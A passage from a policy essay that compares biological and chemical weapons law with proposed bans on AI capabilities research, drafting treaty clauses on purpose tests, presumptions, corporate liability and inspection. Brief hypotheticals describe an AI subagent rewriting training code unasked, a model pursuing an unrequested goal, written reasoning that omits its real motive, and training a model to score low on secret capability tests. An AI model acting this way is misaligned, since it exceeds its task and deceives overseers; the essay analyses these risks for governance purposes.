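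Tuzmukhamedov concludes that the BWC does not ban research and development on defences, whether or not that work counts as a peaceful purpose. But the convention does ban developing germs that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory that studies how a germ spreads may not go on to develop such a strain. The convention doesn't define where research ends and development begins. In April 1989, delegations from the American and Soviet academies of sciences were still discussing how to tell permitted research from unpermitted research, which was the first item on the agenda of their London meeting.

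The BWC's members have relied on openness instead. In 1986 they agreed on confidence-building measures, which they have since amended. ICRC's *1972 Convention on the Prohibition of Biological Weapons* lists what governments are expected to do under these measures: exchange data on laboratories and on national programmes of biological defence research, declare past offensive and defensive work, and encourage scientists to publish their results. The measures are politically binding, but the BWC has no inspectors to check the declarations.

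The conventions' omission of research matters less for weapons than it would for AI. A state that learns how to make a germ more deadly still has to grow it, build something to deliver it and keep a stock, all of which the BWC forbids. In AI, a team that discovers a better training method has often done so by training a better model. A team at a company with enough chips may be able to use the method at full scale within days. A ban that began at development would therefore come too late. The specimen clause for AI covers research from the start, so it has to deal with permitted research that produces what the ban is meant to prevent, a problem the conventions' drafters could leave to others.

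### Dangerous results from protective work

Biologists have argued about this problem for two decades. In 2005 a team published a reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, recount that the team added a statement of purpose late in revising its paper. The statement mentioned "historical curiosity" but gave the work's "fundamental purpose" as providing information to protect public health.

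In 2012 two groups published work on H5N1, a bird flu virus. They had altered the virus until it could spread through the air between mammals, to learn which genetic changes would let it cause a pandemic. This is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new properties. Both groups defended the work as essential to public health, but critics thought the knowledge gained did not justify the risk. A moratorium followed, along with restrictions on publishing the results and a freeze on federal funding that lasted until 2017.

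Both projects would probably pass the BWC's purpose test, because their aim was to protect people or at least to learn something, and laboratories need only small amounts of virus. Critics could object without accusing anyone of wanting a weapon, since they feared that the virus might escape or that somebody else might follow the published method. Examining the scientists' motives more closely would not have reduced either danger.

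### American rules on foreseeable results

American officials responded by asking what an experiment might produce. Grinbaum and Adomaitis trace the usual definition of "dual-use research of concern" to the Fink report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. The definition covers research that "could reasonably lead to" knowledge, products or technologies that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security, even if the scientist's intentions are good.

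In 2007 a federal advisory board adopted the definition and identified seven kinds of research that needed attention, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. The board took some account of purpose, since its second category covered work that disrupts immunity only when done "without clinical and/or agricultural justification".

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that brought dual-use research and gain-of-function research under one system of review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before. The policy never took effect as planned on 6 May 2025, the starting date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5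 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federally funded research that might amount to dangerous gain-of-function work.

The science office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the administration released the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

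The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also do serious harm to society. "Seeks" tests purpose, so a team trying to make a virus more transmissible cannot receive federal funding even if the attempt will probably fail. "Has a substantial risk of achieving" tests foreseeable effect, so the same experiment cannot be funded even if the team wants only to design a vaccine. "Achieves" covers a result that nobody expected.

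The seven outcomes closely follow the board's 2007 list, but the policy drops the exception for a clinical or agricultural justification. Purpose still matters, because reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh the benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. The policy also states that it doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products. A vaccine researcher can therefore argue that the work is worth its risk, but cannot rely on its medical purpose alone.

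A second tier covers less certain cases, where experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". These projects need approval from an independent body, which must be satisfied that they will not become the prohibited kind of research. The body can require the scientists to change their experiments and should normally finish its review within 90 days. The policy does not cover experiments whose dangerous outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely.

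Scientists whose project unexpectedly turns into prohibited research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to report it, even if only because they did not recognise what the experiment had produced, they and their institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy describes this as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Its definition of a biological agent covers biological toxins and almost any microbe that can cause harm, so it applies immediately to a newly discovered pathogen. The BWC is equally broad because it uses a test of purpose.

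The policy's breadth has drawbacks. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down the research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Experts had already called the 2025 order vague and overly broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

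*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that these will stay suspended for now. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, and doctors can treat it. But researchers studying how the bacterium becomes resistant to a drug may have to grow resistant bacteria, and conferring resistance is one of the seven outcomes. Whether such a project is prohibited then depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

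In early December 2026 the policy was only partly in operation. It gave funding agencies until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the new reviews are in place. The prohibition also applies only to federally funded research. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. Most frontier AI research is privately funded, so an AI version of the prohibition would need that legislation from the start.

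The policy's exemption for computational research would not work in a ban on AI research. The policy generally allows purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution on a list of concern. A scientist who wants to make the agent in a laboratory is again subject to the policy. This line works in biology because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but in AI research the code for a better training method is already what the ban is meant to stop.

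### When alignment research makes AI more capable

Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed in 2023 that governments apply the framework for dual-use research to large language models. They adapted the advisory board's categories to AI. For example, they replaced a pathogen's ability to evade detection with a model's unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, and the disruption of immunity with the speed at which models outpace countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software.

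Their categories mostly concern misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and they would class research on powerful generative AI in general as research of concern. That classification could not separate alignment research from capabilities research, because both involve powerful models, though it might be a sensible way to decide what needs an ethical review. A ban would need categories that describe what a project adds to AI, such as a method that lets developers reach the same performance with less computation.

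Training on human feedback shows why alignment research would need such a review. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, include it among the alignment methods "originally designed to prevent harmful output". Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Ball and Hackemann call this a predominant way of turning a base model, which has had only its initial training, into a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

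Training a model to be helpful poses a difficulty because it also makes the model a better product. A test based on purpose would have allowed the early work on this method, but a test based on foreseeable effect might well have forbidden it, since it was not hard to guess that a model trained to please its users would be more useful to them. The field would then have lost one of its main methods.

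Part of the disagreement is about what "more capable" means. Training on human feedback arguably mostly brings out abilities that the model acquired in its initial training. It might therefore count as a small gain if a treaty measured what an expert could get out of the model with enough effort, but as a large one if the treaty measured what an ordinary user could get. Although the second measure would restrict more alignment work, it seems better for a ban meant to stop AI systems from building their successors, because a model that cannot follow instructions reliably is of little use as a researcher.

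Ball and Hackemann worry about a different result. They call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools", because whoever controls the training decides which behaviour counts as good. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The specimen clause would allow developers to train models to refuse these prompts, since its protective purposes include making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A ban on capabilities research can probably leave censorship to other laws. Ball and Hackemann do not want to halt alignment research either, but their examples show that advances in alignment can also help censors.

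### AI systems that do alignment research

Alignment research may also depend on progress in capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two possible reasons. Researchers who study weak systems often cannot tell whether their results will hold for stronger ones. Highly capable systems could also do alignment research themselves, which was the basis of OpenAI's plan for a human-level automated alignment researcher. The paper presents this as an argument for racing to build advanced AI, a policy it rejects. It argues that a race would make safety research less likely to succeed.

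If the first reason is right, a halt would leave alignment researchers studying models weaker than the ones they are worried about. The second reason is a bigger problem for a ban by purpose, because alignment and capabilities research require many of the same skills. A company can choose not to use a system for capabilities research, but it can hardly train the system for alignment research without making it better at capabilities research too.

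The overlap may be smaller in the other direction, from capabilities research to alignment research. A capabilities researcher can usually check whether a change worked by measuring the model's performance. As Navaie argued, an alignment researcher has to show what a system cannot be made to do, which is much harder to measure. Developers can therefore train an AI system on capabilities research with plentiful, reliable feedback, but the resulting system may be good at finding efficiency gains and poor at judging whether a model is safe. If so, a purpose test that permitted only training for alignment research would allow a large gain in capability for a modest gain in safety.

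A ban could still make use of some differences between tasks. Looking for a hidden flaw in a finished model is a narrower task than designing a new one, and a system trained only to find flaws might not become a much better designer. Experiments could test this by training a system on one kind of task and testing it on the other. Until somebody has done this for the system in question, regulators should probably assume that general research skill will carry over.

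### Safety work with little effect on capabilities

Some safety work avoids this problem. Developers often run a separate program, called a safety classifier, that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks disallowed content. Ball and Hackemann describe such controls as easy to change and superficial in their effect on the model. The superficial effect is an advantage for a ban, because a classifier that blocks instructions for making a bomb doesn't make the model more capable.

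Some work even makes a model less capable, such as removing weapons-related text from the data before training. Ball and Hackemann note that a model trained without certain information can't produce it unless someone supplies it later, through further training or in the prompt. But developers also filter their data to remove duplicates and low-quality pages, which improves the model. A project on "data filtering" could therefore help with safety, efficiency or both, and a reviewer would have to look at what the filter removed to tell which.

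For riskier work, researchers could keep their results confidential. The American policy on pathogens suggests similar safeguards, including strong cybersecurity, limits on access to laboratories, and controls on transfers of technology and intellectual property. An alignment team that accidentally found a cheaper way to train models could report it only to an agency.

The H5N1 papers are a discouraging precedent, because the restrictions on publishing them lasted only a few months and ended after the scientists revised the original article. Secrecy also offers little protection if the discoverer has a reason to use the discovery. An AI company could keep a training method from its competitors, as companies ordinarily do, and still use it in its next model. Secrecy would help only if the alignment team could keep the result from the rest of the company, for example by working in a separate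 organisation.

Secrecy also makes other governments suspicious. Under the BWC, states exchange information about their defence programmes because a secret programme to study dangerous germs looks much like a weapons programme. Governments would be just as suspicious of a secret alignment laboratory that worked on the most capable models. A compromise would be to publish what each project is for and how much computation it uses, and to withhold only the methods that make AI cheaper or more capable.

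### A combined test of purpose and effect

A treaty could require AI research to pass both tests. The table shows how three projects would fare.

| Project | Purpose test | Effect test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team builds a monitor to catch deception and expects no gain in capabilities | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| A team seeks a method of training honest models and expects it to make training much cheaper | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
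| A team tries to make models more capable with an idea that experts expect to fail | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Requiring both tests is stricter than using either alone. It stops the honest team whose method would undermine the ban, and it spares officials from having to predict whether a capabilities project will succeed. But it also loses the honest training method in the second row, which may be exactly the kind of work that a halt is supposed to make time for. The American policy's second tier, with its independent review, suggests a way to lose less of it. The following paragraphs are an original draft, modelled on that policy, and could be added to the specimen clause:

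> 4. Research for a protective purpose is forbidden if experts in the field would expect it to make AI systems substantially more capable or substantially cheaper to build.
>
> 5. If experts would consider such a result less likely than not, but more than a remote possibility, the research may begin only after an independent body has approved its design.
>
> 6. Researchers who obtain such a result unexpectedly must stop, report it within 24 hours, and not use or publish it without the body's permission.

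Without the word "substantially", paragraph 4 would forbid most work on training models to behave better, since a well-behaved model is usually a little more useful. But the word also permits many small gains that could add up to a large one. The independent body could keep a running total of each laboratory's gains and lower the threshold as the total rose, though it would miss gains spread over several laboratories unless it compared their results.

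Experts would also find it harder to apply these paragraphs than the American policy. A biologist who alters a virus's surface proteins has a fair idea which of the seven outcomes to worry about. In AI, a useful gain can come from almost anywhere, and its size can be hard to predict. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so experts who had seen it only in small experiments might have expected a modest improvement. In such a case, paragraph 4 would let the research begin, and the ban would depend on the researchers obeying paragraph 6.

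Suppose a company plans to train an existing model to do alignment research by giving it thousands of practice problems. In each one, the model receives a second model with a hidden flaw, designs experiments to find the flaw, and writes training code to remove it. The company is sincere about its purpose, and the amount of computation fits the plan.

The project passes the purpose test because the work is directly related to making AI systems do what people intend. But it would probably fail under paragraph 4, because a model that has practised designing experiments and writing training code on thousands of problems should also be better at improving AI systems in general, and most experts would expect this.

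The company could then propose a narrower project, such as training the model only to find flaws, with no practice in writing training code. The independent body could approve this under paragraph 5 if the company agreed to test the model on a fixed set of capabilities research tasks before, during and after the training. If the scores rose by more than an agreed amount, the company would have to stop. The body would need to keep the tasks secret, because otherwise the company could keep the scores down by training the model to do badly on those tasks.

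The company could also use the model for alignment research without changing its parameters. This is easier to justify because it doesn't improve the model directly. But the model might find a more efficient optimiser while working on something else. A human researcher who did so would probably notice, but if hundreds of copies of the model were running experiments day and night, the staff might not read the result for weeks, and the model might already have used the optimiser in later experiments. The 24-hour rule would therefore have to run from when the result appeared in the company's records, and the company would have to search those records continually.

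On this reading, the combined test would allow existing AI systems to do alignment research, and some narrow training for it, but not the broadly skilled automated researcher that OpenAI planned to build. Scher and colleagues, who consider such plans reckless, would presumably accept that. Someone who thinks such a system is the only realistic way to solve alignment would want an exception to paragraph 4, but that exception would also permit a system that could improve its own successor.

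## Proving what a researcher intended

The weapons conventions bind states, but states act through people, so courts eventually have to apply the purpose test to individuals. Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, point out that both conventions require member states to ban the prohibited activities on their own territory. The CWC also requires them to pass criminal laws that cover their citizens abroad.

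In 1932 the League of Nations' committee thought nobody could prove a hostile intention. Legislators have since tried to address this problem in two ways, with some laws that depend on what the accused intended and others that require a peaceful justification for the material, regardless of intent.

### Intention and justification in national law

Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* makes it a crime to develop, produce, possess, transfer or use a chemical weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. An object is not a chemical weapon if the person who makes or holds it intends it to "be used only for permitted purposes". In judging that intention, the court must take into account the types and quantities of the objects.

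The British Act differs slightly from the CWC, which makes suitable types and quantities a condition of the exception. The Act treats them as evidence of what the accused intended. A careless chemist who kept far too much of a poison but meant to use it in research would fail the convention's test and might pass the British one.

The Act does not state who has to prove the intention. It does require the accused to prove a separate defence, which covers people who did not know the object was a chemical weapon and had no grounds to suspect it, and people who found out and told the authorities as soon as they reasonably could. The contrast suggests that prosecutors have to prove the forbidden purpose.

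The word "only" would make an AI law strict for companies with mixed aims. Under the British wording, a person may combine several permitted purposes, but a single forbidden one makes the object a weapon. A similar AI law would forbid a company from training on human feedback for a permitted purpose if it also wanted a more capable assistant. A main-purpose test would be more lenient. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* has a similar test for military purposes, which rules out using toxicity as a method of warfare where "the main object" is to kill, injure or incapacitate.

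Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), anyone who knowingly develops or holds a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life, but the prosecutor has to prove that purpose. In October 2001 Congress added a second offence that doesn't require this proof and has a maximum sentence of ten years. It applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent or toxin whose type or quantity is "not reasonably justified" by a peaceful purpose in the circumstances.

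For the second offence, the prosecution must prove that possession was unjustified instead of proving intention. Suppose a microbiologist keeps a freezer full of a dangerous culture out of habit for years after the project ended. Nobody could show that the microbiologist wanted a weapon, but the prosecutor need only show that the microbiologist knew about the culture and that no peaceful purpose reasonably accounts for keeping so much of it. The burden of proof stays with the prosecution, but in practice the accused needs an explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes the 2001 offence as broader than the original one.

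Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* also requires justification, and its main offence doesn't include the word "knowingly". It is narrower than the American law in one way, because an agent's type and quantity must both lack justification, whereas either is enough under the American law. British law tests intention for chemicals and justification for biological agents, following the wording of each convention.

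The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* also contains offences that do not depend on purpose. Only people working for the health secretary, or with the secretary's authority, may possess the smallpox virus. A vaccine researcher who possesses it without that authority faces at least 25 years in prison.

| Offence | What makes it a crime | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, Britain | The accused did not intend only permitted purposes | Life |
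| Biological agents, Britain | The type and quantity have no peaceful justification | Life |
| Biological agents "for use as a weapon", US | The accused had a purpose that was not peaceful | Life |
| Unjustified possession of biological agents, US | No peaceful purpose reasonably justifies the type or quantity | 10 years |
| Unregistered possession of listed agents, US | The accused had no registration | 5 years |
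| Smallpox virus, US | The accused had no official authority | Life |

An AI law could copy the American biological weapons law by forbidding experiments or amounts of computation that no permitted purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors would then rely more on plans and computing records than on confessions. But the American law accepts "bona fide research" as a justification, which protects most biologists. An AI law could not accept research in general as a justification, so an alignment researcher would have to justify the particular project, which would be hardest for someone trying a new idea.

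### *Bond* and the breadth of a purpose test

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bond v. United States*, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought a second toxic chemical on Amazon, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times. She wanted to give the friend a rash. The friend could see the chemicals and avoided them every time but one, when she got a minor burn on her thumb and rinsed it with water.

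The local police did nothing, but postal inspectors filmed Bond at the mailbox. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with violating the law that carries out the CWC in the United States by possessing a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty to the weapons charge but kept the right to appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014).

Nobody disputed what Bond had intended. The dispute was over the law, which treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder has a permitted purpose. Prosecutors argued that the chemicals were toxic and that assault is not a "peaceful purpose". Bond replied that "peaceful" should mean "not warlike". An appeals court rejected her argument, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014.

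The majority held that a federal law reaches purely local crimes only if Congress clearly indicates that it should, and that a very broad definition is not a clear indication. It added that an ordinary speaker of English would not call what Bond used a chemical weapon. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the prosecutors' reading would turn the law into "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime", the New York Times reported.

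Three justices agreed with the result but thought the law did cover Bond and that Congress had no power to pass it in that form, according to the ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*. Justice Scalia complained that the majority "reasons backwards" by treating a clear text as ambiguous because it disliked the consequences. On the wording alone, the three seem to be right that the law covered Bond, since revenge is not a permitted purpose.

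Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that few defendants face charges under this law. An AI law could produce many more cases like Bond's, because far more people tinker with AI models than with poisons. Suppose a student rewrites some code so that a small model trains on a laptop in half the time. The student has deliberately made AI cheaper to build, which the specimen clause forbids.

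A court that followed *Bond* would probably excuse the student. But an unwritten exception for trivial experiments could also cover a serious researcher with eight chips, and about half of the innovations that Barnett studied would have needed no more hardware than that.

The alternative is to keep the law broad and rely on prosecutors to ignore trivial cases. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, which accompanies Meselson and Robinson's proposal, takes this approach. The proposal sets no minimum scale, because a threshold would give a "safe harbor" to anyone who deliberately stayed below it. In England and Wales, a prosecution under the main section of the *Biological Weapons Act 1974* requires the Attorney General's consent. An AI law should probably have a similar safeguard, but it would do little to reassure a cautious university, which would have to trust officials to be sensible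 instead of having a legal right to do the work.

### What the accused knew

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Julian Perry Robinson, whose memorandum explained why the conventions ban purposes, ran a joint programme on chemical and biological weapons. Their draft convention would make developing, holding or using these weapons an international crime, like piracy. A state would have to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory, including a foreigner who had done the work elsewhere. The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002, and the British government expressed support later that year.

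Meselson and Robinson's draft convention copied the existing conventions' definitions, including the purpose test, and added two protections for individuals. A person commits the crime only by acting "knowingly", and has a defence if they "reasonably believed" that the draft convention did not prohibit what they were doing. This defence is generous, since criminal courts do not usually excuse people for misunderstanding the law. But an official position or a superior's orders would be no defence. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains that the drafters were more concerned with people in authority than with "unwitting subordinates".

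The same rules would suit an AI company fairly well. An engineer whose managers had described a project as alignment research would have a defence, while an executive who knew the results were going into a more capable product would not. The engineer's belief would have to be reasonable, so the defence would not cover someone who had attended meetings about cutting the cost of the next model.

A knowledge test can also cover people who help with someone else's project. The commentary cites the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat, whom a court in the Netherlands convicted of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq with chemicals that he knew it would make into weapons. Under a similar rule, a cloud company could be guilty if it rented chips to a project that it knew was illegal. The *Biological Weapons Act 1974* goes further by covering anyone who transfers a biological agent and merely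 "has reason to believe" that it is likely to be used for something other than a peaceful purpose.

Drafters also have to decide which intention counts. *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (OPCW Synthesis, 2001) warned of signs that governments might criminalise only the use of biological weapons with "lethal intent", which would have legitimised weapons that incapacitate people without killing them. The article argued for "hostile intent" instead, in line with the conventions.

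An AI law could make the same mistake. A footnote in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". Hardly any defendant would fit that description, because people who try to build such systems generally say that everyone will benefit. Prosecutors could more easily prove that a researcher intended to make AI more capable, which is the purpose a research ban would forbid.

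### A presumption about superintelligence

Both versions of the MIRI agreement remove the need to prove intent for large training runs. AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Neither version provides a way to rebut this assumption. It doesn't apply to Article VIII, so someone who does banned research on a few chips is not assumed to have that aim. The agreement also doesn't make clear whether "limits" means only the caps on computation or includes the need for approval above 10^22 FLOP.

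The presumption that anyone who trains a model above the computation cap is trying to develop ASI would usually be false. Developers have already trained dozens of such models, mostly to sell or share them. But the presumption would be important for enforcement. Article XII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets states act against anyone whose activities are "aimed at developing or deploying ASI". They would normally start with measures such as sanctions, but they could go as far as seizing chips or destroying them by military force. A government facing that decision could hardly wait for a court to establish what a foreign company wanted, so the presumption lets it rely on the amount of computation instead.

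A law that judges intent by the amount of compute used could penalize honest researchers. Suppose a university team has approval for a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP to study how a model learns to deceive. The hardware fails and the team has to repeat part of the training, which raises the total to 1.1 × 10^24. Under a law like the British one on chemical weapons, the team would have committed no offence, because its purpose was permitted throughout. Under a law like the American one of 2001, it could cite the hardware failure as a reasonable justification. The AI drafts would legally treat the team as aiming for superintelligence because its total passed their compute threshold.

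The drafters could keep most of the benefit by separating the power to stop a run from the power to punish people. An official should be able to halt the university's run at once, on the strength of the presumption alone, since the team loses only time if the official is wrong. Before anyone goes to prison, the accused should have a chance to show what the work was for. The following paragraph is an original draft, and could be added to the specimen clause:

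> 7. A court shall presume that AI research had no permitted purpose if the researchers exceeded the computation they had declared, or failed to keep the records that this agreement requires. The researchers may rebut the presumption by showing what the work was for.

Even a presumption that the accused can rebut makes enforcement much easier, because the researchers have the plans, messages and code that would explain the project. It is also reasonably fair if the law already required them to keep those records. It would be less fair to a junior researcher who had left the company and lost access to the files, so the court could apply the presumption to the company and require full proof against individual employees.

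People who come forward also need protection. Article IX of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would set up secure channels for reporting inadvertent discoveries, but it does not exempt people who report from punishment. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* does exempt a person who discovers that they have a chemical weapon and promptly tells the authorities. An AI law needs this exemption more, because an unreported discovery could spread to every chip in the world.

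### Whose purpose counts when an AI system does the research

So far the accused has been a person or a company. When an AI system does part of the research, a court also has to decide whose purpose to test.

Meselson and Robinson's draft defines a person as a human being or, where national law allows, a legal entity such as a corporation. An AI system is neither, so it could not commit the crime. Prosecutors would have to charge the person who gave it the task, or the company.

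If a researcher tells an AI system to find a cheaper way of training models, the researcher has a forbidden purpose, even if they do little of the work themselves. Purpose is harder to judge when the instruction is broad. Suppose a safety researcher asks a system to find out why a model has started lying and to fix it. The system divides the job into dozens of smaller tasks and passes them to copies of itself. One copy rewrites the training code to run faster, though nobody asked for this and the researcher was thinking about safety the whole time.

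If every small task were judged by the purpose of the original instruction, one safety project could justify any amount of work on efficiency. Officials would therefore have to check whether each substantial piece of work was "directly related" to protection. With hundreds of copies of an AI running, they would need software to sort the tasks and would probably examine only a sample themselves.

The company's purpose matters most once the research has produced a result. A company that uses its alignment team's method to build a more capable product has acquired a new purpose, just as a waterworks owner does when he decides to gas someone with the chlorine. The alignment team's good intentions should not excuse that new purpose.

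Under the *Biological Weapons Act 1974*, a director is guilty along with the company if the company's offence is "attributable to any negligence" on the director's part. An equivalent rule for AI would give directors a strong reason to find out what their companies' systems were researching.

An AI system may pursue a goal that nobody requested, and a court can recognize this without deciding whether the system really intends anything. For example, developers might have rewarded the system so often for saving computation that it tries to do so in every task, including safety tests. No person would then have a forbidden purpose, so a law based purely on intention would permit the result.

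A demand for justification works better here because a court can apply it without finding a guilty mind. It can compare the experiments and the computation with the permitted purpose that the company claims. The American wording would need one change, since it covers only what a person "knowingly" possesses, and a company may not know what its systems discovered overnight. A further paragraph, again an original draft, could deal with both points:

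> 8. Research by an AI system counts as research by the person or company that runs the system. They must be able to justify it by a permitted purpose, even if they did not know about it, unless they could not reasonably have discovered it.

This would be hard on a small alignment group that used AI systems to do work it lacked the resources to do by hand, because the group would have to spend some of the time it saved checking what the systems had done.

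### What the records could show

In one respect, research done by AI systems should be easier to judge than research done by people. A scientist's reasons for choosing an experiment mostly go unrecorded, but a company can keep every instruction it gives to an AI system, along with the code the system writes, the experiments it runs and the measurements it takes. It can also record who uses the results.

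Courts could use these records to judge intent, as lawyers already use equipment. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* cites two experts on the CWC, Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, who suggest distinguishing weapons development from permitted research by the "specific equipment used and methods applied". If a company instructed a system to look for deception, but the system used most of its computation to compare the cost of different training methods, the company would have to explain why.

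An instruction does not always show why someone gave it, and the company keeps its own records. Iraq's officials "recreated" their missing delivery documents, and a company under investigation might do the same. Automatic logs made at the time, with a copy held outside the company, should count for more than an explanation staff wrote afterwards.

The most direct evidence of an AI system's intent would be its written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text before they act, and they often include their reasons for choosing one step over another. If a system wrote that it had picked an experiment because the result would make the next model cheaper, a court would have evidence similar to a researcher's private notebook.

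An AI system's written reasoning would not always be complete, and it might leave out the reason that mattered most. A blank or innocent record would therefore do little to clear a company, but an open statement of a forbidden aim would still be strong evidence against it.

Records of actions would fill some of the gaps, although the same experiment can often serve a permitted or a banned purpose. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that checking whether an existing system is doing dangerous research is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Many AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues were unsure whether this monitoring would become less reliable as models grew more capable. They warned that checking what chips are used for might become impossible if capabilities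 kept advancing before an agreement took effect.

The burden of proof would matter more if monitoring became harder. When prosecutors must prove a forbidden intention, gaps in the records help the company. Requiring the company to justify its work would make those gaps count against it, which would give it a reason to use systems whose reasoning people can follow. An honest alignment team would face the same requirement, and might have to turn down a more capable model because it could not show an official what the model had been doing.

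## What inspectors can verify

Before a court can judge intent, someone has to notice that a laboratory may be breaking the rules. Under the CWC, international inspectors check for possible violations. The BWC has almost the same purpose test but no inspectors, so comparing the two treaties gives some idea of what inspection adds to a ban based on purpose.

### A declared laboratory under the CWC

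Suppose a government builds a small-scale facility to make nerve agent for testing gas masks. The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, require it to send the OPCW the exact location, a technical description, detailed diagrams and an inventory of the equipment at least 180 days before work starts. It must also reach an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections will run. Inspectors then make a first visit to check that the building matches the description and that the reaction vessels are within the size limits.

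From then on, the government makes two declarations a year. The first, due 90 days before the year begins, lists how much of each chemical the facility expects to make and for what purpose. The second, due within 90 days after the year ends, lists how much the facility made and by what method, which listed precursors went into it, how much agent the staff used and for what purpose, and what they exchanged with other facilities. It also gives the stock on the last day of the year and the largest stock at any time during the year.

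These figures have to balance. If the facility starts the year with 2 kg of agent, makes 6 kg, uses 5 kg in tests and sends 1 kg to another laboratory, it should have 2 kg left. If inspectors find 1.4 kg, the government has to account for the other 600 g. Shipments abroad get a second check, because the sending and receiving governments must both notify the OPCW.

Part VI of the Verification Annex states what the inspectors are trying to establish. At the small-scale facility, they verify that the government has declared production correctly and that the total does not exceed one tonne. At the other approved facilities, which may make up to 10 kg a year, they have three aims:

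- to confirm that the facility makes no Schedule 1 chemical except those declared;
- to confirm that the declared quantities are correct and "consistent with needs for the declared purpose";
- to confirm that nobody has diverted the chemical or used it for something else.

The government declares the purpose on the form and inspectors check the facts around it, so they don't have to find out what anyone was thinking. They can assess whether 5 kg is a plausible amount for a year of filter tests and whether the equipment suits that work. If the amount was plausible but the laboratory lied about what it did with the 5 kg, inspectors might never know. But the limits on quantity restrict how useful such a lie could be militarily.

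The rules require inspectors to compare amounts with needs only at the smaller facilities, which is a little odd. The larger one must also hold no more than it can justify, but the stated aim of inspecting it is to check that its figures are accurate and that it keeps to the one-tonne ceiling. Perhaps the drafters thought that a firm ceiling mattered more at a site with more capacity. They were also more suspicious of protective work than of medicine at the smaller facilities, since only a facility working on protection has to declare its production methods.

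### Who checks the unlisted chemicals

Inspectors do not routinely check the purposes of chemicals outside the schedules. Perry Robinson explained how inspectors and states divide the work in his memorandum to the British parliamentary inquiry. The schedules then contained 29 individual chemicals and 14 families, and the OPCW's routine inspections covered only those. For every other toxic chemical, including any not yet discovered, Article VI of the CWC requires each state to ensure that people on its territory make and use it only for permitted purposes. Each state's National Authority, the government office that carries out the convention at home, is mainly responsible for applying the general purpose criterion.

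The arrangement is sensible because an international agency can inspect declared plants, but only a national government has the police, customs officers and licensing bodies to deal with everything else. Its drawback is that a government that wants to break the rule is also in charge of enforcing it.

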